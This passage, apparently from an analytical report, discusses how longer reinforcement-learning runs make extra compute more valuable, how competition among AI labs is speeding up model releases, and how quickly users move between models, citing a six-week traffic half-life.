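Extra computing power matters more than it did under RLHF. Reinforcement learning took a day or two for Meta's assistant, but more than eight days for R1-Zero and about another 80 hours for R1. When training takes that long, additional chips can noticeably shorten a round or let a company train several models at once. This is an inference from DeepSeek's figures, since the release counts don't include data on computing power.

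Competition could speed up releases without any technical change. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models in one week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Altman told CNBC that all the companies were picking up the pace, partly because people were back from their summer vacations. The report also points to competition for customers' budgets and to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching. A company under these pressures has reason to release an improvement early or to divide it among several announcements.

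Faster releases also leave less time to learn from each model's users. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it falls by about 44 percent in five weeks, the average delay estimated earlier between a click and a better model. By the time a company has trained on users' reactions to one version, many of those users may have moved to another.
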